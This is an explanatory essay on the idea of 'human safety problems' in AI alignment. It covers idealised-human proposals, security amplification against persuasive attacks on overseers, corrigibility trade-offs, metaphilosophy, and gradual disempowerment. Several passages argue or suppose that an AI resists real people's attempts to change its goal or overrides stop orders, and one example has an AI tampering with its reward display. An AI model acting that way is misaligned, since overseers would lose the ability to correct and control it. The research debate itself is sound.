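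Christiano's proposal is meant to protect against haste, ignorance and outside pressure. He argued that people facing a catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. The AI could reason about the simulation's likely result without running it, which might take an enormous amount of computing, and could learn more by watching real people or asking them questions. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, and said that nobody would want to run an AI with the values as he had specified them. But to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

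One reader compared the plan to building a city on the moon devoted to fixing global warming, and thought people should work on the problem here and now. Another pointed out that a village fool would fail no matter how much time they had, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

A later critic worried that idealised people might go wrong together, through social pressure or by becoming "very twisted" in their unusual surroundings. A defender replied that if outsiders can foresee this, the people inside can too, and they could quarantine part of their community and examine it from outside. The critic answered that they might think of the danger only after they had altered themselves. Including more kinds of people would help them notice more dangers, but would also make social failures more likely. In the end, the two mostly agreed that designers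 need not solve everything in advance but should make sure that the people inside start with the most important warnings.

Dai's *hybrid approach* of December 2018 uses both idealised and actual humans to guide an AI. The AI's ultimate goal is defined by what a group of idealised humans would conclude after full reflection. These humans are simulated and live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment where nobody can manipulate them. The AI cannot work out their conclusions at first, so its designers give it a hint that learning from actual people is a good way to serve the goal for now. If those people later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them.

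Suppose an AI has learned from its users that honesty matters, and ten years later very persuasive propaganda convinces them all that it does not. An AI that simply learned its values from people would adopt their new view. The hybrid AI would consider whether the idealised humans would agree with that view, and might conclude that they would not.

In Shah's first summary of the proposal, the AI would turn to the idealised humans once real people began to contradict one another. Dai objected that real people might all be corrupted in the same direction, so the AI should start estimating the idealised humans' views as soon as it can. Dai added that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal, because they might become corrupted at any time without the AI noticing.

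### Whether sheltered people judge well

Shah said that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people thinking about it from far away. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens agreed to be waterboarded to test this view, and he quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that descriptions had not. Shah added that real life would be a distributional shift for people who had lived only in a safe environment.

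Christiano replied that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views, including this one. Dai agreed and said the advantage of the safe environment is that nobody forces strange experiences on them before they are ready. Shah then took back his claim about trusting real people more. He had thought the environment was meant to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt them, but it was meant to let them control when they had those experiences.

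Christiano conceded that idealisation can distort a person's judgement in other ways. Idealised people might decide they are probably in a simulation and behave differently. If they are selfish, they might also favour themselves over the real people they are supposed to represent. Shah connected this with his example, since an idealised person might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience was important for deciding how to treat somebody else.

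The replies answer the charge that sheltered people must be ignorant, but people who are free to choose their experiences may still not know which ones they need. Hitchens tried waterboarding because other people challenged him. A group of idealised people who all shared his original opinion might never think the experiment worth the pain, so the group needs members who disagree and are willing to challenge one another. Dai was unsure whether the group should discover its values through experience or through deliberation, and guessed that it should deliberate about that choice first.

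Christiano later tried to avoid relying on hypothetical people. In this version, a person living in the real world and protected by their AI chooses whom to trust with a decision, that person chooses someone wiser, and so on. The AI predicts what the people at the end of the chain would want, and ideally none of them could tell their lives from real ones. But people late in the chain might realise that someone made a mistake long ago and keep quiet about it, because correcting it would mean their own world never existed. Christiano did not think the strong form of the scheme could overcome this.

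The philosophical essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises a more basic objection. It argues that imagined better versions of yourself do not provide a single authoritative standard of value, at least without strong assumptions about how such people would turn out. You can give different processes different amounts of authority, and at some point you have to decide who to become instead of trying to predict it. The hybrid approach can still be useful, since someone can reasonably prefer a calm group's verdict to a manipulated crowd's. But its designers make a moral choice when they decide which people to simulate and in what conditions.

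### Splitting dangerous questions

Christiano also worked on protecting the living people who train an AI through iterated amplification. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined a group made up of many copies of himself. If each copy had an irresistible urge, on one day in a million, to destroy the world, the group could guard against this because the copies would rarely have the urge on the same day. But a clever argument that persuaded one copy to sabotage the group would also persuade any other copy that saw it. He defined an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. *Security amplification* means combining people or AIs into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

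His method was to split a question into parts and give each part to a different copy of a person, so that no copy has to consider the whole question. Suppose that the complexity of questions can be measured, and that a group can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person. No piece can then contain such an attack, so an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one person. Building groups out of these groups raises the required complexity further, until attacks are too complex for anyone to find.

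This works only if the parts really are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagined picking questions at random, and measured the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely he was to pick it:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability of picking Q. Half the time, he would choose a larger question at random and pick one of the parts it splits into. "When did this event happen?" is part of "Did this event cause the Great Depression?" and many other questions, so it is more likely to come up than any one of them.

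If every question splits into N parts, the probability of picking a particular part is at least 1/(2N) times the combined probability of all the larger questions that contain it. With 16 parts, a part is simpler than the original question only if those larger questions are together at least 32 times as probable as the original. The part must therefore leave out about five bits of information about where it came from, since five yes-or-no answers distinguish 32 possibilities. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better definition of complexity.

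Christiano also suggested testing whether simple questions are safe by having people try to write attacks. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 2 million a year. He guessed that they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random choice would, so their year's work might be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

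Such a test would find arguments that turn people against the group. It could miss honest mistakes, because someone who gives a nearly random answer to a strange moral question is still cooperating. Splitting a question into parts may not help with these mistakes either. For example, whether to shut down a game full of sentient creatures depends on whether they suffer, whether a saved copy preserves them, and so on. A person might answer each of these sensibly, but someone still has to decide how much each answer matters, and that may be the hardest part.

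The group can also go wrong even when none of its members does. A commenter observed that many people following simple instructions can carry out any computation, so an attacker might get them to run a harmful program that none of them would recognise. Christiano had anticipated a related problem, in which patterns that spread through a group develop dangerous aims. He thought applying the same protections to groups would probably solve it, but he found the subject complicated and confusing.

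He also gave a simpler example, in which a group asks what its user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but by asking them the group has begun to pursue a fixed description of the user's wishes and may resist correction. Members therefore need to understand which kinds of question are dangerous, as well as have good sense.

Splitting also makes the group less capable, which Dai illustrated with translation. A bilingual person may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will do worse. Christiano wrote that after enough splitting, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He hoped that it could learn such skills from the outside world, though this would expose it again to some of the dangers. Dai asked whether an AI built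 from people with so little information could understand its users well enough to compete with AIs built less cautiously. Christiano called this kind of objection reasonable but not decisive.

### The trainer and the user

Security amplification protects the people who train an AI (its overseers), who may be different from its users. Dai had read Christiano's earlier essay on corrigibility as describing one person in both roles, and asked him to explain. Christiano said he usually imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to google.com.

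The engineer trains a system to answer questions. When a customer, Alice, makes a request, the system works out what an AI corrigible to Alice should do next. Dai doubted that "corrigible" was still the right word, because the AI would refuse if Alice asked for its source code or for help breaking into a bank, and Google would not let her modify it or switch it off. He suggested "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead. Christiano had already accepted that such an AI would be imperfectly corrigible because the engineers' motives are imperfect, as with other technologies.

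An engineer who helps build an AI and a user such as Alice need different protection. The engineer, who answers small questions in a quiet office, may be safe from persuasive arguments. Alice, who discusses her divorce with the finished AI every evening, may not be, and designers cannot replace her as they could an unreliable engineer.

### Trained supervisors

Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer had human safety problems, because this would make the technical work much easier. He pictured each AI having its own highly trained supervisors. The AI would learn how they reason, so it would consider whether people were ready for an invention before handing it over, and the supervisors would not necessarily have to approve or refuse every new technology themselves. This addresses ignorance, haste and bias, but it assumes that somebody can recognise good judgement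 and teach it.

Dai asked whether the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training. Shah said they probably would, though he had not thought about it much. Dai replied that such power carries a high risk of corrupting the people who hold it, and that it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevents this. Shah agreed that this might be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the idea.

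Yudkowsky's evolutionary account of power suggests why training might fail here. If people do not discover how they respond to power until they hold it, a trainee could pass every test sincerely and still change after taking the job. Limited terms, shared authority and outside review would reduce the danger, as they do in governments, but would not help if all the supervisors had the same blind spot.

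A commenter on Dai's post *The argument from philosophical difficulty* proposed a more modest remedy. The commenter argued that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about changes in their own values, and that if they are cautious enough and make this clear, a corrigible AI will take care not to corrupt them. Dai thought that people might want to be cautious without knowing how, and that the AI's questions about how to proceed might themselves corrupt their values. He was told that learning to be cautious is a problem with or without AI, and that an AI could help people with it. This is reasonable if people ask for help early, while they can still tell good advice from bad.

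### AI that is good at philosophy

Dai's preferred long-term remedy was an AI that could find and correct moral errors itself. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, he compared three designs:

- **Normative AI:** people solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program in the answers.
- **Black-box metaphilosophical AI:** the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, without its builders understanding how philosophy works.
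- **White-box metaphilosophical AI:** people understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai said its aim was to understand philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning.

Dai considered black-box designs, including Christiano's indirect normativity, risky because people cannot easily test or repair what they do not understand. Such an AI also seems to need superhuman power before it can work out its values, so there is no safe way to test it, and it might cause a disaster before it has worked them out. Dai thought the white-box design might be the most promising. Few people have tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there is little evidence that it is too hard for humans. The white-box design would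 depend less than the other remedies on people's judgement in strange situations, but its builders would still have to recognise a correct account of philosophy when they found one.

One commenter doubted that a white-box design was possible, citing the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Some plausible principles imply that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. People reject this conclusion because it seems wrong to them, not because it breaks a rule of logic. If philosophy depends on such reactions, an algorithm for it needs them as input, and they may be unreliable in exactly the cases where people want help. Dai responded to doubts that AI could outperform thousands of years of moral thought by saying that the AI would not need the answers in advance. Very few people had worked on the narrower question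 of what doing philosophy consists of.

Dai also feared that AI would by default speed up technology more than moral understanding. To show why this *differential progress* matters, he imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons to exist, but if several countries have the AI, they will probably get the weapons sooner. A reader suggested that the AI could quickly learn whatever other skills its users needed. Dai accepted this as one possible solution and suggested another, an AI that is especially good at arranging agreements between rivals. He thought people might have to stop developing AI if nothing else worked.

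His explanation for the imbalance drew on the *polynomial hierarchy*, which computer scientists use to rank problems by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. A sudoku puzzle has a solution if there is a grid that obeys the rules, which is one layer. Leike's search for a plan that survives every criticism has two. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai reasoned that if philosophy can tackle any problem in a very large class, it must be at least as hard as the hardest of them. Training methods that work on problems low in the hierarchy might then speed up engineering while philosophy lags. This is an analogy, since nobody knows how to write most philosophical problems in that form.

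Shah noted that technology may advance faster than philosophy even without AI, and questioned whether AI would widen the gap. He expected AI to have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, and pointed out that it could learn from plenty of philosophy online. He added that people are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement.

Dai answered that technology has far more written material than philosophy, more customers, and experiments that reveal mistakes, so developers can push an AI much harder in engineering before it goes badly wrong. He also asked how people would know that an AI that seemed to be helping with philosophy was not leading them astray. Shah agreed that experiments give technology an advantage when AI works on it directly, and that it would be risky to rely on AI developing philosophical ability for the same unknown reasons that people did.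 He remained optimistic, but had removed that opinion from his newsletter because he had no good argument for it.

More recent writers continue the same disagreement. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely that AI can become good at philosophy, and identifies the main obstacle as the lack of any general way to check the answers. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. A participant in another discussion was more optimistic than Dai about waiting for capable AI, because they expected it to be an assistant with no philosophical views of its own. Such an assistant would be less likely to impose a mistaken philosophy, but people would have to judge which of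 its arguments are good.

### Corrigible to whom

In December 2018 Dai wrote that "in some ways corrigibility is actually opposed to safety", because a corrigible AI will stop protecting a manipulated user from the manipulator if the user tells it to. Christiano replied that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, and that real people may not be the best choice. It could instead accept correction from idealised humans, and he thought iterated amplification could produce such an AI.

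Dai was only partly satisfied. He thought idealised humans might not be perfectly safe either, and that a white-box design might be safer. He also thought corrigibility makes an AI less transparent to other AIs, which makes it harder for the AIs to cooperate.

Christiano's answer also changes what corrigibility protects against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people order an AI to stop 100 times, 90 times because it is making a mistake and 10 times because someone has manipulated them. An AI that always obeys wrongly stops 10 times. An AI that obeys only when it predicts that idealised humans would agree makes 5 errors if its predictions are right 95% of the time. But an AI that is already making a mistake may well be mistaken about the idealised humans too. If it predicts wrongly in a third of those 90 cases, it ignores 30 justified orders, and nobody present can overrule it.

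The better choice therefore depends on whether people or AIs are more likely to be wrong, which may change over time. While AIs still often misunderstand people, letting the actual user stop them seems safer. Shah favoured building a corrigible AI first, then using its help to solve metaphilosophy or switch to the hybrid approach. Dai warned that any damage to people's values before the switch would probably be permanent, because the corrupted people would decide whether to switch.

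### Institutional measures and early tests

Christiano did not think technical design could do everything for users. He expected AI to do most of the work on deliberation in the long run, but thought a lot of damage could happen first. In the meantime, people could study what corrupts values and build AIs that are better at helping users clarify what they want. Companies that make potentially manipulative products could choose safer default settings, which matter most for users who have no strong views about how their own preferences change. Wise people could also gain more influence by acquiring resources or earning others' trust, although this requires everyone else to recognise who is wise.

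By 2026 researchers had tested a few measures of this kind on ordinary AI models. Neither the warning labels nor selection by a standard preference model helped much. Cheng and colleagues tested a more critical AI, which did better than the sycophantic one, but people were more eager to return to the sycophantic one. A company that made the critical version its default might therefore lose customers.

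Conlon and Schwardmann's results give more reason to hope that AI can help people think, but the gain in accuracy came on tasks with a correct answer. To run the same test on moral questions, researchers would first have to agree on the answers.

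## How the idea was taken up after 2018

The clearest documented case of someone taking the idea from Dai is Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), published within weeks of Dai's posts. It sets out six reasons for working on AI safety and calls one of them the "human safety problem". Ngo wrote that Dai had recently highlighted the problem. In a comment to Dai, he called Dai's ideas the main inspiration for the argument, though not the only one.

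### Absolute power and a list of risks

Ngo argued that no human is safe, where "safe" means that giving the person absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. An AI that works out and carries out the values of even a very altruistic person is therefore not enough. The familiar reasons are that power corrupts and that people behave morally partly to impress others. Ngo thought a stronger reason was that people's values seem somewhat incoherent, since treating people as rational agents with goals works in everyday life but fails in extreme cases, such as addictive superstimuli or strange moral predicaments. He thought that if his own brain were run for a billion years, his values would very likely become distorted in ways he would reject today. Yet a good future requires some person, or a succession of people, to keep acceptable values for an astronomically long time.

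He thought sharing power among a group would help, but he doubted that any existing institution would be much safer over thousands of years. A committee is less erratic than one person, but as it grows it takes on the usual problems of democracy, and he did not expect democracy to keep working for that long.

The length of time matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that in each century there is a 5% chance that whoever is in charge permanently adopts terrible values. The chance of avoiding this is about 36% over twenty centuries and less than 1% over a hundred. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every century, the chance of avoiding it for ever is about 90%. Ngo thought AI might help reduce drift in values, and that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable.

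Ngo asks whether a person with unlimited power would eventually produce a good future, while Dai asks whether a person's judgement holds up in the situations that AI creates. Someone who follows an AI's bad advice about a divorce is a good example of Dai's problem, but falls outside Ngo's argument because they have very little power. Ngo's claim is also stronger, because finding one safe person would refute it but would not refute Dai's conclusion that nobody should assume humans are safe without a reason. Ngo's reasoning also does not use the comparison with machine failures that Dai started from.

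Dai asked why Ngo had listed carelessness with dangerous technology as a separate argument, since it too shows that humans are unsafe. A commenter answered that the separate argument was about everyday carelessness and malice, whereas the human safety problem was that perhaps anyone would become careless or malicious with enough power in a strange enough situation. Ngo agreed, and imagined a few wise and kind people running the world with an AI that obeys practical commands but cannot help them with ethics. Misuse would no longer be a danger, but he thought the human safety problem would remain. Dai also said that the 2004 proposal for extrapolated volition had clearly taken human safety problems into account.

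Ngo later added a note to the post saying he no longer really thought of this as an AI safety problem. He did not explain why in the note.

Dai continued to present the idea as one of several dangers of AI. He wrote the list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), which Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the forecast AI 2027, joined as co-author. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that avoiding every item on it would avoid most of the risk. Several entries come from his 2018 argument. People might use AIs they control to cause vast suffering before they reach moral maturity, or might fix their present idea of what is good into an AI's goals. Human-controlled AIs might end up with wrong values through insufficient "metaphilosophical paternalism", which seems to mean that designers do too little to protect users from their own bad reasoning. In 2020 the list gained an entry on persuasion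 tools that ruin a society's ability to think.

Michael Cohen, a reader, thought that a more basic problem came first. Even if a magic box displayed the true amount of good in the world, nobody would know how to build an AI that tries to raise the number by doing good, instead of taking over the world and tampering with the camera pointed at the display. Dai added this problem to the list. It is a good reason to do technical work, because it would remain even if people knew exactly what was good. Solving it would give people an AI that reliably pursues whatever they choose, but the entries about human judgement concern how people make that choice.

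### Values that may already be wrong

In 2018 Dai mostly worried that people's judgement would fail in new situations. His December 2021 post "Morality is Scary" is about faults that people already have. He later classed the post under human-AI safety in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of his own work.

He wrote that many alignment researchers assume people know they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out of it. He thought this was true of moral philosophers and a few others. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he argued that most people form their moral views largely by competing for status within a group, and that this can take morality in almost any direction. One of Storr's examples is Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom readers of The Guardian voted Woman of the Millennium. She was also an anti-Semite who wanted to prevent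 people she considered unfit from having children.

Dai wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures with aligned AI than of a *paperclip maximiser*, the standard imaginary AI that destroys all life to make paperclips. An aligned AI would give people with frightening values the means to act on them. Calm conditions might not help much, because even a sheltered group of idealised humans could compete for one another's approval.

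The fullest reply came from a commenter who thought that nearly everyone's morality is a status game, and that philosophers play it too, in a group with different rules. The commenter believed that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that the game affects only which values they pretend to have. An AI could look past the pretence and give each person a private world, as separate from other people's as they liked. Some of these worlds would be unpleasant, since people could fill them with low-status characters to lord it over, but the commenter still greatly preferred this to an AI turning the world into paperclips.

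Dai did not find that reassuring. He guessed that such a future would be about halfway between paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips are worth 1 unit and the best future 10³⁰ (invented numbers), halfway is 10¹⁵, a quadrillionth of the best. The commenter replied that this would disappoint a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, but that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. Dai said he wasn't one either, but he found the view plausible enough that he did not want to rule it out before people had time to think.

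Their disagreement about where values come from is harder to settle. Attitudes to slavery changed much faster than genes do, so if the commenter's theory is right, the change must have been in what people professed or in what they believed about the facts. Dai asked for evidence for the theory, and asked what will happen when everyone has AI advisers to help them play status games, including the one moral philosophers play. The commenter saw damage to a person's reflection as a problem in aligning AI with a single user, and thought researchers should study it in that setting first.

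### Whether mistaken values correct themselves

People with bad values might still improve with an AI's help. Christiano had argued that an AI only needs to be roughly corrigible at first, because it would want to understand its overseer better and would correct its own errors. He described this as a broad *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points that all lead to the same place.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai applied this argument to the overseer. The overseer and the AI form a system whose values may also be wrong, for example because the overseer admires moral certainty and tries to silence critics. Helping such a person get what they want will bring them closer to their true values only if those values have a broad basin of attraction too. If they do, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with a rough version of them,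 so corrigibility would lose one of its main advantages.

One commenter replied that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Suppose someone's factual mistakes and unwillingness to hear criticism both start at size 1, and each round of reflection halves the mistakes but increases the unwillingness by 20%. After ten rounds, the mistakes have shrunk to about 0.001, while the unwillingness has grown to about 6.2. The commenter expected reflection to go well if people were careful and started from sound general principles of reasoning, which are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions. Dai asked how likely such care was when, by a generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophy.

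Another commenter thought that Dai's examples were unfortunate but would be catastrophic only if they became permanent. The commenter considered corrigibility safer because it leaves people free to change their minds, whereas an AI that has learned their values may lock in its best guess. Dai answered that people who dislike changing their minds may make their errors permanent themselves, and that if an AI had learned such a person's values, others could perhaps inspect those values and see that they were unsafe.

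A third reader worried that values might go wrong through small changes that each generation accepts, and suggested giving less weight to the judgement of future people who could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. This would discount people who spend their lives with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, but not cruel people who are good at hunting.

### Other people as paperclip maximisers

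Even if everyone's values improve with reflection, they may not become more alike. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks whether a common argument about the danger of AI values also applies to other humans. He draws the same kind of parallel as Dai, but he takes the question from Robin Hanson, an economist who had criticised how people discuss AI risk, and mostly examines Yudkowsky's views.

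The argument is that value is fragile. Two sets of values may agree in ordinary situations but diverge over the extreme outcomes that a powerful search finds, so a future that is perfect by slightly wrong values may be worthless by the right ones. This reasoning applies to human values as well as a machine's. Carlsmith borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noted that utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. Alexander joked that, taken far enough, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religion would have everyone singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes, and strict moral rules would make everyone a libertarian.

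Yudkowsky had said that a future would lose its worth if people replayed one ideal experience for ever or lived in machines that simulated happiness. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such futures, which would seem to make them paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Carlsmith pointed out that nobody had defended the convenient assumption that they would all come to agree if they reflected for long enough. The argument, carried to its conclusion, implies that people should trust nobody's values except their own, and should not trust even those after reading a book or falling in love.

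Carlsmith did not accept that conclusion. He thought that many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser, and that if small differences between humans turn out to be harmless, some small differences between humans and AIs may be too. The comparison can therefore reduce concern about AI as well as raise concern about people.

Carlsmith asks whether one person's values would be good by another person's standards, while Dai is mainly concerned with people whose values fail by their own standards. The two concerns overlap when a person changes over time, because the later self may count as the other person in Carlsmith's question.

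A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* objected to treating everyone with different values as a threat. The commenter argued that if human values were incompatible, every birth would be bad for the people already alive, because it would reduce their share of power. They also doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a good point about a world in which people trade and keep one another in check, but it does not apply to Carlsmith's case, where a single agent gets to rearrange the whole universe.

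### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (late 2025), Dai called a problem *legible* if the company leaders and policymakers who decide when to release AI systems can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment.

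He reasoned that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may release it despite problems they do not understand. Suppose a company knows that its model sometimes helps people build weapons, but doesn't realise that it also slowly damages its users' values. If researchers fix the first problem a year sooner, the company releases the model a year sooner, and there is less time to discover the second. Work on legible problems, the ones leaders understand, could therefore do more harm than good, and making an illegible problem legible would be almost as valuable as solving it.

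The main objection was that leaders may not delay a release even for problems they understand. A commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by whichever ones would actually delay a release, though it may then apply to few problems. Other readers thought the point was already implicit in what safety researchers do, and one cited a 2023 talk that advised working on problems that AI companies would not otherwise solve in time.

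When readers asked for examples, Dai wrote *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It describes human-AI safety as the risks of catastrophe or vast suffering that come from the interaction between human nature and the design of AI. Under that heading he lists conflicts between people's values, the desire for things like status that not everyone can have, and distributional shift as "a source of human safety problems". He also says that power may reveal bad values as well as corrupt good ones. He felt some hopelessness about explaining the whole list to the people who matter, and hoped that future AI advisers might understand it. One commenter saw a difficulty with this hope, because philosophy requires precise reasoning and the ability to notice confusion, and improving these in an AI would probably make it more capable at everything else too.

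In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of brief comments, Dai concluded that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades. He therefore doubted that it was possible without a long pause in AI development. Critics answered that a pause of that length would never happen, or that even decades might not be enough for problems people have worked on for centuries. One of them drew Dai's parallel without using his term, remarking that we have not solved "alignment of powerful humans" in 10,000 years of trying.

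### Wiser people and wiser AI

Some researchers have tried to turn such worries into a programme of work. In early 2024 one of them listed goals for AI besides keeping it under human control, putting making "AI-powered humanity wiser" first and citing Dai's long advocacy of metaphilosophy. The researcher suggested training AIs on difficult philosophical questions before they face them in high-stakes situations, and teaching them to recognise when an answer rests mainly on intuition. In those cases an AI would defer to humans, perhaps to particular ones, and the plan would depend on choosing people whose intuitions are better than the AI's.

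The same researcher described an unusual way an honest AI could harm its user. Alice and Bob might each lose all their money, so both would benefit from agreeing in advance that if one of them does, the other will share what they have left. Suppose Alice first asks an AI whether she will be the one to lose. She will then accept the agreement only if the answer is yes, and if Bob knows she asked, he will refuse. The AI told her the truth and did what she wanted, but she has lost the chance to insure herself. The researcher doubted that people with access to a very capable AI would have the foresight to avoid such questions.

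A more radical response is to let AI make the decisions. In an interview with Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe and that handing important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He wants people to first build AIs they trust to do moral philosophy. Like Dai's 2018 suggestion of transferring power to safer AIs, his proposal relies on people to judge which AIs are safe.

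### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and behaviour it wants from the model. The constitution addresses several of the harms that concerned Dai. Anthropic asks Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit their psychological weaknesses, flatter them or encourage dependence they would not endorse on reflection. Claude should also support independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have a large effect on what a whole society believes.

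These rules would help someone who feels uneasy about relying on an AI, but would be less help to someone whose reflection has already changed. The constitution does not use Dai's term or cite him. Carlsmith helped write it, but that does not show that these provisions come from his essay or from Dai.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to the trade publication THE Journal, the models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, so the two companies' approaches differ less than they may seem to. Like corrigibility, human control offers less protection when the person in control is wrong. An AI can still warn that person, since it can accept an order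 to stop and say that the order looks rash.

### How far the term spread

Few people besides Dai have used the term. In early 2025 LessWrong's index page on human-AI safety listed 24 posts. Many of the posts that Dai didn't write have little to do with his idea. They include an advertisement for a fellowship and a report on AI errors in answering medical questions. The Alignment Forum's version of the page listed seven posts. When Dai asked on another forum for research on human safety problems, someone thanked him and promised to look at his links.

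Readers have not ignored the posts themselves, as the LessWrong page shows:

| Dai's post | Date | Points from readers' votes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" | December 2018 | 69 | 38 |
| "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" | December 2018 | 102 | 25 |
| "Morality is Scary" | December 2021 | 221 | 116 |
| "A broad basin of attraction around human values?" | April 2022 | 114 | 18 |

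These figures make one of Dai's explanations less convincing. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai suggested that people avoid discussing the role of status in morality because talking about status lowers their own. But "Morality is Scary" is the post most directly about status, and it has by far the most votes and comments. The explanation could still hold for professional research, since commenting on a forum may risk less status than building a career on the subject.

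In *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*, Dai offered a different explanation, that researchers prefer philosophical problems with a technical side because the others are harder to attack. This fits the record better, because commenters on his posts repeatedly asked for examples or wondered what a technical researcher should do differently, and newcomers have little to start on in a subject without standard experiments. The vocabulary may add to the difficulty. One critic who thought the work was worth doing still disliked the word "metaphilosophy", on the grounds that people tend to avoid anyone who uses it.

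Dai also blames Yudkowsky's early influence for the belief that metaethics was solved and that alignment researchers could handle the remaining philosophy themselves. He compared AI companies that employ almost no professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. One reply was that earlier philosophers lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. Yudkowsky's influence is a plausible cause, but it cannot explain why researchers who disagreed with him about much else also didn't work on the subject.

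How people define the field probably matters more. In a discussion with Dai in early 2020, Shah noted that four people interviewed about their optimism on AI risk had all taken "AI risk" to mean accidents in which an AI works against its users. Dai objected that some dangers come from both technology and human nature, as when people believe a bad argument from an AI and then order it to do something terrible. Another researcher feared that a broader meaning would attract vague philosophy and make machine learning researchers distrust the field, though Dai mostly persuaded him with evidence of how people had used the phrase. Someone who accepts the narrow meaning can agree with everything Dai says about people and still think it belongs to another subject. Ngo eventually took a similar position.

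## Human safety problems and gradual disempowerment

Dai's term had spread little by 2025, when a related idea found a much larger audience. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Within about a year the phrase was in common use in AI safety, according to *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by one of the paper's six authors. The Economist and The Guardian had run articles on the idea, and a friend told the post's author that the paper was the most discussed at DeepMind that year.

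Kulveit and colleagues, like Dai, describe how the future could go badly even if AI does more or less what its owners want. They start from institutions, whereas Dai started from the weaknesses of human judgement.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

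Companies pay wages because they need workers, and other companies compete to sell those workers things they want. AI that does the work more cheaply removes the reason to pay wages, and people who lose their wages lose much of their influence as customers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and spends the rest on AI that does the work of five people. The other spends everything on AI and gets the work of ten. Investors who want the best return will choose the second company, even if they wish no one harm.

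States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives ordinary people some power even where they cannot vote, since officials can stall and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil already depend less on taxpayers, so they are a partial precedent. Suppose a general strike would stop 60% of a country's production today but only 3% once AI does most of the work (invented figures). The right to strike might remain unchanged in law and still lose nearly all its force.

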